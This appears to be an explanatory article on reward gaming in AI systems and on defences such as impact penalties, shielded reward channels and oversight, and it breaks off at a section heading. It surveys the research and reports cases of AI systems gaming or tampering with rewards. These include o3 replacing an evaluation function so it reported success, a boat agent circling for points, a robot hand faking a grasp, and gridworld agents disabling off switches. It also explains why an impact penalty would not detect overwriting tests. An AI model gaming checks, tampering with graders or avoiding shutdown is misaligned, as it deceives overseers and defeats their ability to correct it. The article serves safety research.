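# Impact penalties, shielded reward channels and adaptive oversight as defences against reward gaming

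## What reward gaming is and where a defence can act

Reward gaming is behaviour by which an AI system earns a high measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. It arises in reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program tries things out, receives a numerical score for the results and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers use these methods to train game-playing programs, robots and large language models, though language models have usually learned to predict text first. "Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" are common names for the same behaviour. Researchers often use the terms loosely, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) titled the same paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* as a preprint and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* at a conference. Some researchers do distinguish between terms. *Towards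 Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for what it does once in use.

### Rewards and proxies

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is the world it acts in. At each step the agent observes the environment and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, in practice a neural network with adjustable parameters. A reward function turns the result into a number, called the reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. Later rewards often count for a little less. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now. The value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. A chess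 program that gives up its queen may get no reward for the move itself, but the move has a high value if it leads to a win. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

All of this takes the reward function as given, but designers can rarely write down the true reward, the one that would express what they want. They instead train on a proxy reward, which they can compute and which usually correlates with the true reward.

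The standard example of reward gaming is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent learned to play CoastRunners, a game that most people would say is about finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each loop to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

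*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of proxy rewards for language models: a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, the judgement of another AI system, and an automatic check such as a set of software tests. Even automatic checks, which seem the most reliable of the three, can reward bad reasoning. A checker that tests only the final answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning.

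A proxy can track the true reward well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once an agent optimises the proxy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a designer who notices that a cleaning robot's success rises with the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer then rewards the robot for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain.

### Exploiting a flawed reward and tampering with the channel

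The boat earned its points under the rules, without interfering with the scoring system, so the fault lay in the rules. Reward gaming also includes reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the reward channel, the whole path from what happens in the world to the number that the learning algorithm receives.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a clear case. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's model o3 a task built on programming-contest problems. The model wrote a solver that returned a minimal program whatever the problem was. It then replaced the evaluation function, in the running software, with a stand-in that reported success every time, and so its accuracy came out as perfect. (A model receives no reward for its score in a test like this. METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what earned reward in training.)

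The two cases also differ in whether the agent could have known what its designers wanted. The boat agent could not, as it had no general knowledge of races. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan to cheat on a different task adhered to the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten, so ignorance of the designers' wishes is no longer much of an explanation for reward gaming.

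*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists several places where tampering can happen: the human feedback that trains a reward model, the observations the reward model receives, the code that implements it and the machine register that holds the result. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sorts these into tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. Tampering and exploiting a flawed reward need different remedies. A more accurate reward would have stopped the boat, but it doesn't help if the agent can tamper with the grader (the program, model or person that scores its work). In that case, the designers have to protect the software, the hardware and the people giving feedback.

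However, the border between exploiting a poor reward and tampering is blurry. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human judgements to grasp an object, but learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The hand could be said to have exploited a poor reward or to have corrupted the evaluator's view. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of the wider problem, arguing that a reward function could in principle forbid every form of tampering if its description of the world included the effects. That condition would be hard to meet. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, every objective exists somewhere physically, on a computer or in someone's head, and an agent acting in the real world may be able to reach it.

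### Why a better reward is not enough

The obvious response is to write a better proxy. How good would it have to be? Skalse and colleagues gave this question a precise form. Write J_true(π) for the expected true return of a policy π, and J_proxy(π) for its expected proxy return. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

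In that case, moving from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. An unhackable proxy can still assign the same expected return to policies whose expected true returns differ.

Their example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room has a true reward of 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy reward is higher for a clean attic (true reward 1) than for a clean bedroom and kitchen (true reward 2), so the proxy is hackable. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, provided that the robot cleans each room fully or not at all.

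The guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random some of the time. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten has an expected proxy return of 0.9 and an expected true return of 1.9. A policy that always cleans only the attic gets 1 on both. The second policy scores higher on the proxy but does only about half as much useful work.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards must be indifferent between all policies. The argument is easiest for policies that may depend on the past:

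1. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither reward is indifferent. Then some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both.
2. Toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of these two to follow. By varying the weight one can produce any expected return between worst and best.
3. Now take any other policy. One weight matches its true return and one weight matches its proxy return.
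4. If the weights differ, a coin with a weight halfway between them gives a policy that beats the one in question by one measure and loses to it by the other. That contradicts unhackability, so the weights must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that depend only on the current state. They also show that it holds even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, and among policies that are nearly deterministic. Useful exceptions exist when the set of policies is finite, as in the house with three rooms. But a neural network's parameters vary smoothly, so training does not select from a small finite set of policies.

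This theorem is easy to overstate because the definition counts any badly ranked pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would encounter. For example, the paper notes that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that gaming has occurred only when the true reward falls below some acceptable level. Skalse and colleagues also say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to lead to gaming. But the theorem does rule out a simplified reward that is safe however hard one optimises it. They therefore conclude that designers must limit the policies an agent can adopt, control the optimisation, or do something other than optimise a reward. Even a designer who could specify the true reward would still need to protect the reward channel.

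### One training step

To see where such a defence could act, follow a language model through one step of training on a programming task. The model writes code and runs it, which may change files on the machine. The grader then runs its tests and returns a score G. The learning algorithm compares the score with a reference level b, for instance the average over several attempts, and changes the model's parameters θ. In the simplest version, known as REINFORCE and set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the change is

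Δθ = α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is the step size and the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in situation s. Attempts that score above the reference level become more likely and attempts below it less so.

The formula has no term for how the model obtained G. Suppose nine honest attempts score 0.4 each, and a tenth scores 1 by overwriting the tests. The average is 0.46, so the update pushes the model towards the cheat with a weight of 0.54 and slightly away from each honest attempt.

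A defence can act at four places on this path. First, it can change the agent's incentives so that gaming brings no benefit. An impact penalty does this by subtracting from the reward in proportion to how much an action changes the world or the agent's own options. Other ways are to penalise straying from a trusted policy, or to have the agent plan using its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by rewriting that function. Second, a defence can protect the reward channel, by keeping the grader out of the model's reach or by collecting feedback so that influencing it brings no benefit. Third, it can strengthen the overseer, the person or system that decides what counts as good work, and revise the grading when the policy finds an exploit. Fourth, it can alter the update. A monitor reads the attempts, and developers penalise the ones it flags or use the flags in another way. Impact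 penalties act at the first place, shielded reward channels at the second, and adaptive oversight at the third and fourth.

Impact penalties might also help against reward gaming, although Amodei and colleagues proposed them for side effects, which they treated as a separate problem. In their example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase that stands in its way. A reward that leaves out the vase is a flawed proxy, and tampering often requires an unusual change to the world, which a penalty might catch. Penalties are less promising for the boat, because its targets reappear and circling the lagoon causes very little lasting change.

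Many of the ideas behind the later defences appear in that 2016 paper, whose authors described them as preliminary. Besides impact penalties it suggests:

- a reward function that is itself an agent and searches for cases where the learner's claims of high reward are false;
- reward for the future states an agent plans to reach, so that a plan to replace the reward function can count against it;
- blinding the agent to how its reward arises;
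- careful engineering, including formal verification and a sandbox between the agent and its reward signal;
- a cap on the reward, which would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt;
- training learned rewards to resist inputs built to fool them;
- several rewards at once, which helps unless one behaviour fools them all;
- a reward function fixed before the agent starts to act, at the cost of never correcting it afterwards;
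- indifference to chosen variables, such as the content of the reward function;
- trip wires, deliberate weak points that raise an alarm when the agent uses them, though a capable agent might recognise them.

The paper also discusses scalable oversight, or how to train an agent when careful evaluation takes too many resources to repeat for every attempt. One suggestion is to show the agent its real reward on only a small fraction of attempts and have it learn which easily obtained signals predict the reward on the rest.

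To judge a defence, we need to know what it assumes (a sandbox, for instance, depends on being free of bugs), how gaming survives when an assumption fails, and what experiments found, and on what kind of system. Much of the early work used gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, which may have little to do with modern language models. There is some evidence that the problem itself carries over. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models placed in the old safety gridworlds, with no training for the task, earned high visible reward while doing worse on the hidden safety objectives. We need separate experiments to learn whether a remedy that works in a gridworld also works on such models.

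## Relative reachability, a penalty on lost options

An impact penalty needs a way to measure how much an agent has changed the world. Counting rearranged atoms is no use, because every choice, even the choice to do nothing, rearranges atoms, and the differences grow over time. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, made an early attempt to define what people mean by a small change. They give the AI system the goal

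U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline is a world in which the system never came on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine that the switch-on signal has to cross an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The designers choose millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that switching the system on makes to the probability of any combination of their values. The hope is that no system could take over the world without disturbing some of these quantities.

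Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, but they describe a problem with setting the penalty weight μ that later penalties share. Designers could start with μ so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. But the useful range may be very narrow or may not exist, and then a single step takes the system from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this problem in a later kind of penalty by adjusting the weight while the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur.

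Designers also have to choose the right quantities. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an example of Armstrong's in which a system's actions push the Earth very slightly off balance, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would count as trivial compared with that shift.

### Measuring lost options

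Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, do without a list of quantities. They look at which states of the world the agent can still bring about, where a state is a complete description of the environment, including the agent's own position. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state that is four steps away has a reachability of 0.96. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ = 1, which is the undiscounted case, the number of steps stops mattering and R is the highest probability of ever arriving.

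The penalty compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

The sum runs over every state y, and |S| is the number of states, so the penalty is the average loss of reachability relative to the baseline. Because of the maximum with 0, states that become easier to reach don't offset states that become harder to reach. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times d, where β plays the role of μ.

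An example is a world with four states, in which the agent is on the left or the right and a vase is whole or broken. The agent can walk from side to side and break the vase, but can't mend it. In the baseline state the agent is on the left and the vase is whole, so it can reach all four states. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so the undiscounted penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Walking to the right incurs no penalty, because the agent can walk back.

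With discounting, reversible actions also incur a penalty. If γ = 0.9 and each action takes one step, the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475 for breaking the vase and 0.0475 for walking to the right.

Relative reachability averages over all states because a simpler penalty, for being unable to return to the baseline, reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action. Breaking a hundred vases is then penalised no more than breaking one. Earlier methods for safe exploration used roughly this simpler penalty, with the starting state as the baseline. It works poorly for the many tasks that require some irreversible action. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, for example, and a good penalty should let it do so but still discourage it from wrecking the kitchen.

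Relative reachability distinguishes between small and large damage, though less sharply than one might expect. In a world containing only two vases, breaking one puts two of the four states out of reach and breaking both puts out three, for undiscounted penalties of 0.5 and 0.75. With more vases, each one the agent breaks adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. The penalty therefore gives an agent that has already broken several vases little reason to spare the rest.

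### Three baselines

The baseline is supposed to represent what would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues compare three versions:

- the starting-state baseline, which is the state in which the agent began;
- the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted;
- the stepwise baseline, which is the state the world would now be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

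The starting-state baseline can penalise the agent for changes it did not cause. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a customer who will eat it. Once the sushi is eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so the agent is penalised even though it did nothing. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The inaction baseline removes this incentive because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had never acted.

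But the inaction baseline has a flaw of its own, called offsetting. Now a vase is on the belt, and it will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward for taking it off. With a discounted penalty, the following happens:

1. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the baseline soon contains a broken vase.
2. The agent takes the vase off the belt and collects the reward.
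3. The agent's world now differs from the baseline. If it would take four steps to break the vase, a state with a broken vase has a reachability of about 0.96 from here, against 1 from the baseline. The agent pays for this small loss at every remaining step.
4. The agent puts the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks, the world matches the baseline and the penalties stop. The agent keeps its reward.

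This is reward gaming caused by the penalty. The task reward was also a poor one, since the agent received it for the act of rescuing the vase and not for the vase being whole. Victoria Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that in the first version of this environment, the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect more reward. She stopped this with what she called a hack. Once the vase is back on the belt, the agent can never catch up with it.

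The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it receives any penalty for that action in the same step as the reward. From then on, the baseline contains an intact vase, because the vase stays intact if the agent does nothing. Putting the vase back on the belt would bring a new penalty and no benefit.

However, a simple stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what follows if the agent does nothing from now on, once from the current state and once from the baseline state. They compare reachability along these two "inaction rollouts", giving later steps less weight. The vase breaks only in the rollout from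 the current state, so the agent is penalised when it lets go.

This still leaves a gap, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an open door. An agent must open the door to leave the house and go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The rollouts predict this, so the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to close it.

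*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives another example, in which a car has to accelerate to reach its destination. Once it has accelerated, doing nothing means running a red light and hitting a pedestrian, so the stepwise baseline gives the car no reason to brake. Stuart Armstrong commented on the post that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. In the door example, the broken vase counts as damage before the agent opens the door and as normal immediately after.

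So some offsetting is desirable. The stepwise baseline discourages putting the vase back on the belt, which would undo the task, but it also discourages closing the door, which would undo only a step taken to complete the task.

It also relies on inaction being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if doing nothing on a winding road means a crash, the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that the rollouts can exaggerate harm. A robot that jumps is penalised for a bad fall, because the simulation doesn't let it prepare to land.

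### The gridworld experiments

The 2018 paper, revised in 2019, tested combinations of baseline and penalty in small gridworlds. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and stored the estimates in a table. The results are averages over 20 runs of 10,000 attempts each. Scores came from a performance measure hidden from the agent, with 1 for the best behaviour and 0 for the unwanted behaviour.

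Besides the sushi and the vase, there was a box that blocked the agent's way. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would stay for good. A slightly longer route pushed it to the right, and the agent could still move it from there. The results for relative reachability were:

| Test and unwanted behaviour | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
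| Sushi: taking the dish off the belt | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Vase: putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed in three of four versions | Passed |
| Box: pushing it into the corner | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The version that passed the vase test with the inaction baseline was undiscounted and penalised only losses of reachability. Taking the vase off the belt makes no states unreachable, so the agent had no penalty to remove. The versions that failed either used discounting or penalised gains as well as losses. Rescuing the vase makes states reachable that are unreachable in the baseline, so an agent penalised for gains can remove the penalty by letting the vase break.

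The simpler penalty, for being unable to reach the baseline state, failed the box test with every baseline. Whichever way the box was pushed, the agent ended up on the other side of it and couldn't restore the original arrangement, so both routes received the maximum penalty. The simpler penalty passed the sushi test even with the starting-state baseline, but only by accident, because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did and the penalty never varied.

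An agent with no penalty scored about 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so those two tests show which penalties avoid creating new problems. Only the box test shows a penalty preventing a side effect that the agent would otherwise cause. The researchers also chose β separately for each penalty and environment, picking the value that scored best on the hidden performance measure, which designers outside a gridworld don't have.

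In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the attempt before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses of reachability disabled the switch, including the version that had passed all three earlier tests. Agents also penalised for gains left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can discourage the agent from making changes that people want. They had no results of their own for the stepwise baseline on this test, because their implementation assumed a deterministic environment and the test's environment was not deterministic.

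### Why the average does not scale

To compute the penalty exactly, the agent needs the reachability of every state from every other state. A room with 100 floor squares and ten breakable vases has about 100,000 states (100 × 2^10), which form about ten billion pairs. One kilobyte of computer memory has 2^8192 possible states. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact method is intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. The method also needs a simulator to work out the baseline.

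A penalty based on exact states is unsuitable for a large world, because the agent may never be able to restore any state perfectly. In an appendix, the 2018 paper defines a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state, but someone then has to decide what counts as similar. The paper also suggests averaging over a set of representative states, and giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

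These suggestions give up some of the original appeal, which was to avoid side effects without specifying what people care about. Krakovna told AXRP that a useful impact measure probably can't be independent of human values. One example in the interview, also Armstrong's, is an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People wouldn't mind if the water was ordinary, but they might if it was special. She thought an explicit impact term could still be useful because it would make the reward function easier to interpret.

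Researchers working on language-model agents have studied simpler forms of the lost-options problem. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies agents' actions by whether they can be reversed. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to look, using tasks in which merely reading something can rule out a change that the agent needs to make later.

### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room can't later put flowers in it. They therefore give the agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Each future task is to reach some goal state, and in the simplest version all goal states are equally likely.

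That reward alone would bring back interference, since an agent might save the sushi in case a later task involved it. To prevent this, the method imagines a reference agent that has done nothing since the beginning. Suppose our agent needs n steps to reach the goal of a future task and the reference agent needs n′. In a deterministic world, the task is then worth

γ^max(n, n′).

If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, n′ is infinite and the task is worth nothing, whatever our agent does. If our agent breaks a vase that would otherwise have stayed whole, n becomes infinite and the agent loses the value of every task involving the vase.

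The agent therefore has no incentive to interfere in a deterministic world. The maximum of n and n′ is never smaller than n′, so no behaviour can earn more of the extra reward than doing nothing. The incentives are also the same as those of relative reachability with the inaction baseline, because its penalty for each goal state is γ^n′ − γ^max(n, n′) and the agent cannot influence the first term.

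This argument fails when the environment is random. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't stop the person when this happens, and it shouldn't break the vase itself the other nine times. To behave this way, it has to compare its world with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average over all occasions. A simulator can rerun the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do the equivalent outside a simulator.

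The future-tasks version also needed less computation. The agent samples ten possible goals at a time, and a small neural network can estimate how hard they are to reach. The researchers set β to the highest value at which the agent still did its current task, a rule that doesn't depend on a hidden performance measure.

They tried the method on the sushi and box tests, a room with a vase in the way, and two puzzles in which the agent collected coins among boxes that it could leave stuck. An ordinary agent caused one side effect per attempt in the vase and box tests, two in the puzzle with two boxes and three in the puzzle with three. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting state helped only with the vase. The exact future-tasks method caused no side effects and no interference wherever it ran, but it ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The neural-network approximation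 could handle that puzzle and averaged 1.04 side effects per attempt there, compared with 0.53 in the two-box puzzle, 0.22 in the box test and 0.12 in the vase test. It prevented most of the side effects but was unreliable even in gridworlds.

Another change was the return to the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Krakovna told AXRP that she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good choice. But the inaction baseline brings back the incentive to return the vase to the belt. Krakovna and colleagues leave that problem to the task reward, which should be given for every state in which the vase is whole, not just for the moment of rescue.

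This requires designers to write a better proxy reward, but the penalty was introduced because such rewards are hard to write. Lindner and colleagues see three further problems. Many tasks have no clear state of completion. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept other side effects. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. Krakovna herself was unsure whether designers could list all the consequences they want from a task such as curing cancer. She also pointed out that "doing nothing" is a specific action in a gridworld but has no clear meaning in the real world.

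Both methods have a further weakness when the agent is powerful. They count the options that remain open to the agent, not to people, and they don't penalise the agent for gaining new ones. Naiff and Goel argue that a powerful enough agent has so many actions to choose from that it could change the world drastically and still keep its ability to reach its goals. One response is a penalty on changed abilities, which applies to gains as well as losses.

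## Attainable utility preservation, a penalty on changed abilities

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty on changed abilities, which they call attainable utility preservation (AUP). They picture reward design as a repeated process in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does and then correct the reward. A correction doesn't help if the agent has already wrecked equipment needed for the corrected task. So the agent should stay able to pursue the right goal even before designers have specified it.

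AUP tries to achieve this indirectly, by having the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues guess that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, spilled paint on a factory floor gets in the way of many goals, probably including the right one. If the guess is correct, designers could even draw the auxiliary goals at random.

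### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Each auxiliary goal is a reward function R_i. Write Q_i(s, a) for the return the agent could get on that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Write ∅ for the action of doing nothing. The penalty adds up how far the action moves these values, in either direction:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The size of the values depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether a goal pays 1 point or 100. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by a scaling term,

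SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

and train the agent on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. Loosely speaking, it expresses how wrong the designers think their reward might be.

Relative reachability has nearly the same form as AUP, but its auxiliary goals are to reach each possible state, and it penalizes only losses. AUP also penalizes gains, to cover cases such as an agent avoiding shutdown. An agent about to be switched off will soon be unable to achieve anything, so avoiding shutdown raises almost all its auxiliary values, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't count that increase.

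Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, worth 10 if the agent does nothing and 12 if it disables its off switch. The penalty is 2 and the scale is 10, so disabling the switch reduces the agent's reward by 0.2λ. With λ = 0.5 the reduction is 0.1, and the agent will still disable the switch if doing so brings it more than 0.1 in extra reward.

Now suppose the agent's task is to repair a program, and it can overwrite the file of tests so that they always pass. The auxiliary goal doesn't depend on that file, so its value is 10 whether the agent overwrites the file or does nothing. The penalty for cheating is therefore 0, however large λ is.

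### Which gaming the penalty can deter

These two cases suggest that an impact penalty can deter reward gaming that gains control or destroys options, such as disabling an off switch, locking out the people who would correct the reward, or seizing lasting control of the machine that computes it. These actions change what the agent could achieve on many different goals. The penalty does little about gaming that is easy and has only local effects. For example, OpenAI's o3 got a perfect score by replacing an evaluation function in running software, a change that affected almost nothing else.

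A result in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, shows how lenient the penalty is towards reversible actions. Suppose the agent can reliably get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way. Then the value of a goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ between the two states by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.996, values can run as high as 250, but a change that the agent can make and undo in one step each way moves them by at most 1. The leniency is deliberate, as it lets an agent push crates around and put them back. But an agent that has kept a copy of the original tests can put those back too.

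The penalty might even favour cheating. Suppose an honest repair requires reorganising a database, which raises the auxiliary value from 10 to 10.5, while overwriting the tests leaves it at 10. If both earn the same task reward, the honest repair scores 0.05λ less after the penalty.

Designers could add an auxiliary goal that depends on the test file. Turner and colleagues expect the penalty for an action to grow with its relevance to the auxiliary goals, so the agent would then be penalised for tampering with the file. But the designers would have to foresee the exploit to add this goal, and in that case they could protect the file instead.

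### Five gridworlds

The 2019 experiments used five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, walking into a pacing person, disabling the agent's off switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The agent scored 1 for completing its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it was not told about the loss. The standard setting used 30 auxiliary goals, drawn at random for each trial, and a λ of 0.67.

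| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Full AUP | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP comparing one step only | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP counting only losses | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
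| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Relative reachability | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

The off switch is the test closest to reward tampering. Full AUP passed it, but had the large advantage of a perfect model of the gridworld and planning nine steps ahead. The one-step version had to learn from experience and compared each action with a single step of inaction. One step is too short because the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch, so it could do nothing for one step and still disable the switch on the next.

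If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on and γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 250, while waiting one step and then disabling it has a value of 249. The difference of 1, divided by the scale of 249, gives a penalty of about 0.004λ. Full AUP instead simulates several steps of inaction, by the end of which the agent is off, so the penalty is substantial.

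Raising λ didn't fix the one-step version. Reaching the goal ended the attempt, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty for finishing equalled the scale and the agent received 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent therefore never finished a task by reaching the goal, and those were the only settings at which it left the off switch alone.

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for AUP's use of auxiliary goals to measure ability. Still, five random goals were enough to protect the crate, although none had been chosen with crates in mind. This supports the guess that abilities rise and fall together, at least in worlds with a few dozen states.

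### SafeLife

The next test was much larger. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a game on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Simple patterns can grow into complicated ones, and an agent can cause a distant change by disturbing one cell. The agent earns points by creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells, then heads for an exit. The green patterns around and between these are worth no points and are often fragile, so a careless agent tends to destroy them.

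To score the side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the game run for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, then compare the green cells with those in a copy of the game where the agent never acted. The score reflects how many cells changed and how far they moved. They insist that the score is only for testing. Training an agent to spare green cells would be easy, but researchers would learn nothing from it about side effects that nobody had thought to list.

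For the 2020 paper, Turner and two colleagues trained agents on four SafeLife tasks. Random goals over billions of states would have been very hard to learn, so they made a single auxiliary goal in three stages:

1. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a small neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
2. For a million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from any situation.
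3. The agent then trained on the task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps in the basic set-up, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The auxiliary reward had no obvious meaning, and nobody chose it to protect green cells. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects relative to no penalty | Task reward relative to no penalty |
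|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The AUP penalty reduced side effects on every task, though by widely varying amounts. A cruder penalty on the number of cells changed from the start protected green cells about as well or better on the first three tasks, but the agent earned less reward. Almost nothing changes by itself in those tasks, so counting changed cells approximates the hidden score. AUP did clearly better on the fourth task, where the cruder penalty usually left the agent wandering without any reward.

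Some results remain hard to explain. More auxiliary goals had led to fewer side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one goal worked better than four or eight, which surprised the researchers. Results also varied with the levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. The researchers evaluated the agents on their training levels, so the main comparison doesn't show how the agents would behave on new ones.

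The experiments also provide little evidence about reward gaming, because the researchers measured collateral damage and designed none of the four tasks to let the agent tamper with its score.

### Choosing the goals and the weight

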